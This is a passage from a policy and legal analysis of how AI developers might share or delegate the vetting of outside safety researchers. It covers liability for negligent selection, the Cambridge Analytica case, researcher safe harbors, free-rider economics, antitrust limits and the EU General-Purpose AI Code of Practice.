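A developer that carelessly chooses an intermediary could be liable for physical harm that results. The Minnesota Supreme Court, in another decision on FindLaw, quoted the standard rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, a hirer is liable for physical harm to others if it fails to take reasonable care to employ "a competent and careful contractor" for risky work, or for a duty that the hirer owes to third persons. Vetting could fall under either description. The law firm Littler recounts that the contractor and a driver in the Minnesota case had already settled, but the claim against the farm that had hired the contractor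 continued.

Under this rule, the hirer is liable only if it was negligent in choosing the contractor. Travel Market Report's *Should Advisors Be Concerned About "Negligent Selection of ICs?"* quotes the Minnesota court as saying that most states recognise the claim and that the claimant must prove the hirer's own negligence. North Carolina's model jury instruction, published by the UNC School of Government, requires proof that the contractor was incompetent when hired, that the hirer knew or had reason to know this, and that the incompetence caused the injury. A developer would have a good defence if it checked a broker's record, staff and security before signing, but not if it picked the cheapest broker and asked no questions.

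When the law does not allow a company to delegate a duty, choosing a contractor carefully does not protect the company from liability. The company and the contractor are both liable, according to a second document from the UNC School of Government, so a victim can sue both. It is unsettled which of a developer's duties cannot be delegated, but deciding to reduce a model's safeguards is more likely to be one of them than checking a researcher's references.

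A developer that wants to distance itself from its broker's mistakes has to give up some control over the broker's decisions, because the more closely it directs the broker, the more the broker looks like its agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that, under agency law, a principal's liability extends to how it selects, trains and oversees its agent, but only for foreseeable harm.

A broker can agree by contract to indemnify a developer, which means covering the developer's losses from a claim. A victim can still sue the developer, which then has to seek the money from the broker. The indemnity therefore protects the developer only up to the amount the broker can pay. Insurance can increase that amount, but insurers would have few past claims to help them price this risk, and they could exclude the catastrophic cases that worry developers most.

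### One misuse case under two arrangements

Suppose a developer lets a security researcher use a version of its model that will write working attack code. She says she wants to measure how much the model helps attackers, but she uses it to break into a hospital's network. Equipment fails and injures a patient, and a court sets the damages at $40 million. The researcher has no money, so the patient's lawyers look for someone else to sue.

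It turns out that her university had recently dismissed her for selling research data, and that nobody had called to check. Some scholars would call this negligent if the chance of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeded what the company gained by taking the risk, though others dispute that test. If the call and a wider background check would have cost $2,000 and lowered the chance of such an attack by one in a thousand, the expected saving was $40,000, so skipping them looks careless.

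The table shows whom the lawyers could blame for each failure.

| Alleged failure | In-house program | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing this researcher | The developer, which skipped the check | The broker, which skipped the check |
| Choosing this broker | Does not arise | The developer, if it knew or should have known that the broker's checks were poor |
| Missing signs of the attack in the usage logs | The developer | Whoever agreed to watch the logs, and probably the developer if it kept them |
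| Reducing the safeguards | The developer | The developer |

The broker faces the first claim instead of the developer, and may share the third. But the developer still decided to reduce the safeguards, so the claim over that decision would survive even if the broker had made every call and found nothing wrong.

Suppose the court finds both organisations liable and lets the patient collect the whole sum from either. The broker has promised to indemnify the developer in full, but it has only $3 million in assets and an insurance policy that pays up to $10 million, so the developer still loses $27 million. The developer could have demanded a larger policy, but the premium would have added to the broker's running costs, which the developer might well have been funding. Under its in-house program, it could have sought reimbursement only from the researcher, who has no assets.

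The broker therefore leaves the developer better off by about a third of the damages in this case. If the damages had been $5 million, the indemnity would have covered all of them. Delegation protects a developer best against harms of ordinary size, but frontier developers need careful vetting mostly because of the very large ones.

### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of a company paying for an academic's access comes from social media. In November 2013, a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", created by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at a British university, launched on Facebook. The app collected data about the people who took the quiz and their Facebook friends. Only 272 people in Canada installed it, but Facebook estimated that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000 Canadians, according to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that took part in the Canadian case.

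In 2014 and 2015 the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica paid the researcher, through a company he controlled, to collect and transfer Facebook data. The firm wanted to create personality scores for about 30 million Americans, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Facebook learned of the sale in December 2015, according to the SEC's complaint, as quoted in an enforcement database at NYU Law. The public learned of it in March 2018, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then opened an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook $5-billion settlement in Cambridge Analytica privacy case is approved by FTC* (2019).

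Facebook settled with both agencies on July 24, 2019, and paid the FTC $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) had alleged that Facebook broke a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could see their data. It also alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers or their apps before giving them access to vast amounts of data, and only required developers to accept its terms. The agency said Facebook enforced those terms inconsistently, often according to whether it profited from the developer. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would stop sharing friends' data with apps, but the FTC alleged that it kept sharing this data with some apps until at least June 2018.

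Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that for more than two years it had told investors someone might misuse its data, when it knew someone already had. An AI company would risk the same charge if it described a danger to investors as hypothetical after an outside researcher had demonstrated it.

The FTC's order added an outside check on Facebook but left responsibility with the company. Facebook had to cut off app developers that did not certify compliance with its policies or could not justify their need for particular data. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy effects of every new product, and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove, had to gather its own evidence instead of relying on management's word. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,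 had to certify compliance personally, and a false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties.

This case offers AI developers only a limited lesson about brokers. Kogan got access as an app developer, through a route open to almost anyone. Facebook did almost no vetting and had not delegated it to another body. A broker that asked who was funding the project might have stopped him, but it would not have changed the privacy settings that the FTC called deceptive or what Facebook told its investors.

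### A safe harbor with outside reviewers

The aftermath also made platforms warier of researchers in general, and Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to avoid the same outcome. In their 2024 proposal, a company promises both a legal safe harbor, meaning it won't sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbor, which protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. Under the legal safe harbor, the company gives up claims under the main US law against unauthorised computer access and the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research.

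The developer keeps its security rules. Researchers may test only the systems it lists, must leave other people's data alone, and must report flaws promptly. They usually keep the details confidential for 90 days so that the company can fix the flaws. But the company does not make the final decision about who acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

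As the first section described, universities and other outside bodies can vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them, while the developer keeps some control of access.

A researcher registers a project in advance, giving names, an institution, the account's key, a timeline and any topics that would normally break the rules. If the company's systems later flag the account, staff look for a registration. If they don't find one, they can suspend the account. If they do, they check that the institution is genuine, the activity matches the plan, and the researcher has followed the reporting rules. If the company still has doubts, it can suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. At that stage, the company can also ask the researcher's department whether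 it stands behind the work.

This design helps the developer by letting it hear about flaws before the public does. Its staff can also tell a registered experiment from an attack without investigating each one from scratch, and they have a documented reason for having let the account run. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, says in its guidance on safe harbors that clearly stating that research is authorised may help distinguish it from a data breach under many privacy laws.

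The same paperwork can hurt the developer. Every flaw report is dated, so if a company does nothing for 90 days after receiving one, the report is evidence of what the company knew and when.

The promises also cover less than they may appear to. The paper refers to "indemnifying" research, but its model commitments don't include a promise to pay anyone's losses. A safe harbor stops the company from suing the researcher, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a victim from suing the researcher, the reviewing university or the developer. The paper also leaves open how to protect intellectual property as the number of researchers grows, and calls for more empirical study of the effect on misuse.

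### What companies and governments have taken up

Protection for researchers has advanced further than delegated vetting. In January 2024, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor proposal, though they still found its scope ambiguous. That March, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor. A later policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that few companies gave concrete protection to good-faith safety research. The Federation of American Scientists contrasted this with a July 2023 White House pledge by leading companies to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

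Government support has been mostly advisory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, endorsed safe harbors for third-party evaluators as a way to increase transparency. The US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith researchers since 2022, but the policy defines good-faith research as work on security flaws. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be covered.

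HackerOne tried to fill this gap on January 20, 2026 with a standard statement, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it authorises AI testing and promises testers legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes the framework as voluntary and notes that it covers safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security. The framework builds on a 2022 statement that many companies had adopted for ordinary software, so developers' lawyers would find much of it familiar.

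None of these steps lets an outside body decide which researchers get access. Companies have been more willing to promise not to sue researchers than to let someone else choose them. One possible reason is that companies give up little by promising not to sue, since they can still limit what a researcher sees.

### Whether the blame moves

Evidence from courts so far suggests that blame stays with the company that held the data or built the system. Facebook paid by far the most of anyone involved in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Kogan and the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, which no longer exists, settled with the FTC by accepting restrictions on how they do business.

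The sums have kept growing. In August 2026 Meta, formerly Facebook, settled related claims by six states for $459.2 million. On September 25 a New Mexico jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, and on October 21 a judge ordered it to pay the state $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The judge called the statements part of "a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public," according to Picchi's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*. Meta says it will appeal.

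The $25 billion reflects more than one academic's access. The jury also considered statements about hate speech and misinformation, and it counted violations by the number of people each statement reached. Both there and at the FTC, the charge was that Facebook had misled people about its own conduct. A developer that described its access arrangements accurately would avoid much of that exposure, with or without a broker.

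Canadian courts have dealt more directly with the duty to monitor outsiders, and they have disagreed. In 2023 a Federal Court judge rejected the privacy commissioner's attempt to hold Facebook responsible, according to Tech Newsday's *Federal court backs Facebook in fight with Canada's privacy commissioner* (2023). The appeal court reversed that decision the next year. The Supreme Court of Canada is now considering, among other questions, how far an organisation must monitor the third parties to which it discloses personal information, according to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*. The court heard the case on March 19, 2026 and reserved its decision (docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). A ruling for Facebook would make delegation look safer, at least under Canadian privacy law.

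The public's view is harder to establish. The New Mexico jurors are the nearest thing to a sample of it, and they were willing to blame Facebook for its part in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But they were judging only Meta, and didn't have to divide the blame between a platform and an independent body that had approved the researcher, because no such body existed.

A developer would have reason to expect to bear more of the liability and blame than a broker. It is richer and better known than any likely broker, and it made the system that caused the harm. Plaintiffs would gain little by suing only a small charity, and reporters would put the developer's name in the headline. Some legal scholars and policy writers want to change this by statute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from some claims over users'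 misuse in return for private oversight. Without such a law, a developer can rely more on a broker to screen out dangerous researchers than to take the blame if one gets access.

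## Shared vetting costs and the free-rider problem

A broker that takes little of the blame can still save developers money by checking a researcher once on behalf of several companies. This saving is V in the first section's comparison, and it is probably the easiest term to quantify. Paying for the broker is harder to arrange, because developers that contribute nothing also benefit from some of its work.

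### What vetting involves

Before giving a researcher access, a developer needs to know who she is, what she wants to do, whether she can do it, who else pays her and how well she protects data. Some of the answers are the same whichever developer asks.

| Check | Typical work | Could developers share the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirm her name and employer, search sanctions lists | Yes |
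| Competence | Read past papers, call references | Mostly, though deeper access may require other skills |
| Security | Examine how her institution stores data and controls accounts | Mostly, though some developers will want stricter rules |
| Conflicts of interest | Ask about funding, shareholdings and job offers | The facts, yes; each developer may judge them differently |
| Purpose | Read the project plan and decide what access it needs | Only in part, because each project and model is different |

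Assessors go through similar checks. OpenAI's screening of Transluce's staff includes checks that another developer would have to repeat if it brought in the same people.

The European Union's AI Office has begun work on a common standard for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A common standard would save each developer from writing its own requirements, but someone would still have to check each evaluator against it.

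### Five developers and 200 researchers

Suppose the same 200 researchers apply to five developers, and checking one researcher costs $1,000. Each developer spends $200,000, so together they spend $1 million on largely duplicate checks. One shared body would spend $200,000 on the checks and, say, $100,000 on overhead. If the developers split this equally, each would pay $60,000 and save $140,000.

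The figures are invented, but the overhead could rise to $800,000 before the shared body cost as much as five separate programs. The saving is more sensitive to how much the developers' applicant pools overlap. If each developer attracted 200 researchers and none applied to more than one developer, the shared body would have to check 1,000 people and would cost $1.1 million, more than separate vetting. With these numbers, sharing saves money as long as there are fewer than 900 different applicants.

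Developers also have to trust the result of the shared vetting. If each one repeated $700 worth of checks on every researcher, the saving would be gone. A developer that expects to be blamed for admitting the wrong researcher has good reason to repeat some of the checks.

Shared vetting also spreads mistakes. If the broker misses that a university dismissed a researcher for selling data, all five developers may admit her, whereas five separate checks would have given five chances to discover the dismissal. A wrongful rejection spreads in the same way and leaves the researcher with nowhere else to apply.

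A saving of $140,000 is too small to change a frontier developer's decisions. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the yearly capital spending of top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion. The time of the few employees who understand both the models and the security risks is probably worth more to the company than the money, but those employees also judge a project's purpose, which is the hardest part of vetting to share.

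### What non-members get for free

A broker can limit the cost saving to the developers that pay by giving its findings only to them. A developer that doesn't pay might learn from a researcher's application that the broker had cleared her, but it would not see the broker's file on her or hear about later problems.

Any developer can use published safety research, such as a method for detecting deception in models, even a developer that gave outside researchers no access. That developer may also gain customers if outside scrutiny of other companies makes people less worried about AI in general.

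Industry money helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. A developer that paid nothing can therefore test its models just as thoroughly as one that paid. Restricting the test to its funders would defeat much of its purpose, because any company could produce a dangerous model.

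### The public-goods game

Economists study free-riding with a public-goods game. In one version, five developers can each contribute 5 units to a shared scheme, and each contribution gives every developer 2 units of benefit, whether or not they contributed. If *k* developers contribute, each contributor has a net benefit of 2*k* − 5 units and each non-contributor has 2*k*.

If all five developers contribute, each nets 5. If one doesn't contribute, it nets 8 and the other four net 3 each. The table shows one developer's net result for each possible number of other contributors.

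| Others contributing | If it contributes | If it holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

In every row, a developer is 3 units better off holding out than contributing. Each contribution costs the developer 5 units and creates 10 units of benefit, but the developer receives only 2 of those 10. If all five developers reason this way, nobody contributes and they all get nothing. Joining is worthwhile only if membership brings a separate benefit worth more than 3 units.

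Cheaper vetting could be that benefit, but its value depends on how many developers join. Suppose a unit is worth $40,000, so the benefit must exceed $120,000, and members split the cost of vetting on top of their contributions. With the earlier figures, each member saves $140,000 if all five join, $125,000 if four do, and only $100,000 if three do. A developer therefore gains by joining only if at least three others are members. Full membership and no membership could both be stable, and the scheme starts with no members. A charity that paid the $100,000 overhead would make the scheme easier to start, because a developer would then gain by joining with only two others.

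The game leaves out some things that help cooperation. A developer with a great deal to lose from public distrust might get back more than 5 from its own contribution, and so contribute whatever the others do. Developers also face the choice repeatedly. If the others would stop contributing for good after one defection, a defector gains 3 once and then loses 5 in every later round. A developer therefore does better to keep contributing if it values each round at more than three-eighths of the one before. This threat works only if developers can see who has contributed, which is easy with money but hard with access, as the dispute over OpenAI's pilots showed.

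### Ways to make joining pay

The simplest remedy for free-riding is to reserve some benefits for members, which could include the broker's vetting files, warnings about researchers who broke the rules, and early notice of flaws. The drawback of early notice is that safety knowledge does less good while the broker withholds it from non-members.

Developers could instead make their pledges conditional. If a pledge takes effect only when all five have signed, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 8, so signing becomes the better choice. But any developer can then block the scheme by refusing. A lower threshold prevents a single developer from blocking it but brings back free-riding. With a threshold of three, the three signatories each net 1 while the two outsiders each get 6, so every developer would prefer to let others sign.

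Pressure from insurers or customers avoids this problem because it affects each company separately. In the game, a premium discount worth more than 3 would be enough. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices. The insurance gave each member a private reason to join, in addition to the benefit of safer neighbours.

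AI developers may have to wait for such discounts. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's risks, unlike those of cars, are systemic and global, and think insurers will need the support of strong liability laws. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require both audits and explicit insurance cover for public contracts. The contract requirements could start sooner, but they would have little effect on a developer that doesn't want the contracts.

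The last remedy is a compulsory fee, which in the game leaves every developer with 5 and removes the chance of getting 8. Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund, but their plan includes a formula that a legislature could adopt. Each company would pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large listed company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on the company it was assessing.

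If a fee is compulsory, developers can't leave a slow or careless broker, so the broker has less reason to improve. This drawback doesn't appear in the game because the shared scheme is assumed to be worth having.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

AI companies already share an industry-supported nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't vet researchers for them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its news items. All six companies have a seat on its board. A member must be able to build or widely deploy frontier models, have a record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute.

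The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Equal shares of the 2025 revenue would be $500,000 per member, but the annual report does not include a fee schedule. It also does not mention any penalty for a member that contributes little.

The benefits the Forum does offer fit the theory fairly well. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about ways around safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders don't get this information, which gives them a reason to join, though members must also worry about leaks to rivals. The Forum publishes its general guidance free for anyone to read, including *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series that offers some advice on third-party assessments.

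The Forum's AI Safety Fund is closer to the public-goods game, since it pays for research that everyone can use. The four founding companies and four philanthropic donors put together about $12 million in 2023. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. Amazon and Meta share the benefits but are not among the supporters it lists, which may just be because they joined the Forum after the fund began.

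An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The companies' own association therefore now decides how to spend the remaining money, which is meant for narrowly defined projects. Koivula and Tlaie had suggested the fund as the starting point for their much larger scheme and had cited Meridian as the precedent for independent management. The fund shows that rivals will pool money for safety research, but its eight donors gave $12 million in total, little more than the smallest yearly payment a single company would make under Koivula and Tlaie's plan.

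Donors outside the industry cover much of the remaining cost. METR relies on donations, while the companies it has assessed provide access and free use of their models. This keeps METR's income independent of its findings. But charities are then paying for work that benefits the developers, which gives the developers less reason to set up their own fund.

### Assessors with a common floor

Assessors also have a free-rider problem. They all benefit if the public trusts their reports, but an assessor that insists on good working conditions may lose the job to one that accepts worse conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to prevent this by setting minimum operating conditions for outside assessments.

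AEF-1's strength so far comes from disclosure. Once Transluce has reported how far its pilot at OpenAI met the standard's conditions, readers can compare that pilot with others, and the next assessor can use the report as a starting point in its own negotiations. A written standard is also much cheaper to run than a staff of inspectors. But a developer can decline the conditions, and the assessor must then either report the gap or refuse the work. AEF-1 will have more force if the assessors that developers most want to hire are willing to refuse work on those grounds.

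### The nuclear industry's institute

The US nuclear industry went much further. The companies that ran its power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Around 2010 it had about 400 employees, and its members funded a yearly budget of about $100 million, more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

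The institute's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and considers the grades when setting premiums.

Because the institute can't close a plant, it influences a stubborn company through that company's peers, directors, insurer and regulator. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to deal with the company's management, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

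Reactor operators had less reason to free-ride than AI developers do. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires all reactor operators to help pay if claims from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Another serious accident could also have led the government to shut every operator's plants. AI developers don't have to pay for a rival's accident, and they might gain the rival's customers. They do share some of the damage, since the Hugging Face incident brought political pressure on the whole industry. But the nuclear scheme needed a licensing regulator, an insurer and shared liability to keep working.

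### Competition law

Any pooled scheme among AI developers is an agreement between rivals, which antitrust law restricts. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, outright. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A body that only checks researchers' identities and security should be fairly safe under this test, because it lowers costs and leaves developers free to compete.

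A shared broker would be riskier if developers agreed to reject anyone it rejected, because an excluded researcher could call that a boycott, particularly if she had criticised them. Agreeing to limit how much access any member could grant would also add risk, because it would stop developers from competing to be more open. The safer design lets the broker report what it found and leaves each developer free to admit people the broker turned down.

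The debate in 2026 has been about a much bolder form of cooperation than shared vetting. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working with its top competitors on safety. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that, within a week, an antitrust suit accused four companies of coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers. An agreement to share vetting is very different from an agreement to slow development, but a company already facing such a suit may hesitate to start any new joint project.

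The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would protect part of this cooperation by creating an antitrust exemption for organisations that exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) names the Frontier Model Forum as one of the bodies through which they could do so, and lists Google among the bill's supporters. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also tried to get a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

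The U.S. Senate bill would fit shared testing better than shared vetting because it covers "evaluating" and "testing" for risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. But a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. Developers that set up a broker to save money would have trouble proving that. The exemption for exchanging information also excludes boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, so it probably wouldn't protect a joint blacklist of researchers.

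Officials have been sceptical of the industry's requests for wider antitrust exemptions. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another top US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

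A vetting body may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption even for these agreements, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. Engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe work.

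Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over exemptions suggests. A broker could send its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Koivula and Tlaie propose putting an independent nonprofit in charge so that rivals don't settle the details among themselves. Competition law therefore seems to explain developers' caution about joint slowdowns better than it explains the absence of a broker.

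### Credit for being more careful

A careful developer may have a different reason to stay out of a pooled scheme. If every member gets the same credential, customers and recruits can't tell which members let researchers ask difficult questions about their models and which did the minimum. According to Amodei, Anthropic has used its safety practices to attract staff. It would lose some of that advantage if a shared broker made every developer look equally open. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum has this flaw because every member meets the same requirement of having a safety record.

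Weaker members gain the most from a common badge, so they have reason to resist anything that would distinguish them from stronger members. The stronger members may then do less, or leave and run their own programs, which makes the badge less valuable to those that remain.

Grading the access each developer gives would help with the free-rider problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, based on how much the auditors could see and how much they had to rely on the company's own statements. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A shared broker could likewise publish how many qualified teams each member admitted, how much access those teams got and how long they waited. Members would split the cost of vetting researchers but still compete on what they let those researchers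 do.

The nuclear institute chose not to publish its grades, which may make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes. Its best members get lower insurance premiums and the respect of other executives. AI developers don't yet have an insurer that would lower premiums for a good grade, so a careful developer would probably want its grade published. Publishing grades would give careless developers a reason not to join.

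## Regulatory credit and legal protection as inducements

A government can reward a careful developer without rewarding its less careful rivals. If admitting outside researchers shortens an investigation, reduces a fine or makes a lawsuit easier to win, the developer has a private reason to admit them. This benefit is regulatory credit, R in the first section's comparison.

Regulatory credit often takes the form of a developer safe harbor, which reduces a developer's legal exposure if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit. A researcher safe harbor, such as the one Longpre and colleagues proposed, instead protects outside researchers, and the developer gives up legal options to grant it. A legislature could offer developers a safe harbor in exchange for granting one to researchers, but a law that creates only a developer safe harbor would not reduce researchers' legal exposure.

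### What each form of credit does in a dispute

| Form of credit | Effect | Whom it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed compliance | The authority assumes the developer met its duty unless there is evidence that it didn't | Regulators |
| Affirmative defence | The developer avoids liability by proving certain facts, even if it was careless | Injured people who sue |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the claimant brings evidence against it | Injured people who sue |
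| Reduced penalty | The developer still loses but pays less | Regulators |
| Confidentiality of shared findings | Others cannot see the findings or, under the strongest rules, use them in court | Claimants, rivals and the press |
| Eligibility for public contracts | None in a dispute, but the developer can sell to the government | Nobody |

The form of legal protection can greatly change a developer's expected loss. Suppose an injured person sues a developer for $40 million and has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the developer's expected loss is $20 million. If certification is an affirmative defence and the developer has a 90 percent chance of proving that it was certified, the expected loss falls to $2 million. If certification only creates a presumption that lowers the claimant's chance of winning to 40 percent, the expected loss is $16 million.

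If such a suit comes once every twenty years, the defence is worth $900,000 a year and the presumption $200,000. A developer with no other reason to want an audit would pay $500,000 a year for one that earned it the defence, but not for one that earned it only the presumption. These figures are invented, but any legislature faces the same problem. Weak protection may not persuade developers to do anything new, and strong protection leaves more injured people without compensation.

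### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they have done so. The code's safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the most detailed official text so far on what outside evaluators should get. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

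Before releasing a model, a signatory must run its own tests and have qualified outside evaluators test it too. These evaluators should get the same kind of resources as the company's own team, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, chains of thought, relevant training data and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the Code.

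A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than an earlier model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip testing if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain itself to the EU's AI Office.

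The chapter also covers models already on the market, where its requirements are closer to ordinary researcher access. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with few safeguards. They must publish the criteria they use to assess applications. The company still decides who meets the criteria, but the text does not prohibit it from asking a broker to do this.

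These evaluators also get a researcher safe harbor. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks), less than half the 90 days in Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Because the promise covers these evaluators, a researcher whose application the company rejected probably couldn't rely on it.

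### What signing earns

A company that signs the Code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing therefore gives a company some relief from government access in exchange for letting in evaluators it chooses.

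Under the Act's text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only a formal European standard creates a presumption of compliance. Following the Code may also count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Since August 2, 2026, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a one-tenth reduction in that maximum would save it €60 million.

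The Act also protects the confidentiality of information signatories send to the AI Office, and the chapter states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection clearly stops an injured person from using the underlying facts in court.

The offer attracted most of the leading Western developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta is not listed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before the Commission could begin to fine companies, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the Code.

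It is much harder to show that the credit changed who got access. Anthropic and OpenAI were using outside testers years before the Code existed, so they may have earned credit for work they would have done anyway. Meta shared its best internal model with METR in early 2026 without the benefits of signing. The provision on free access to released models would be a better test, because it requires something developers were not generally doing. If signatories published their criteria and the number of applicants they admitted, outsiders could see whether the Code had opened access to anyone new.

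### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

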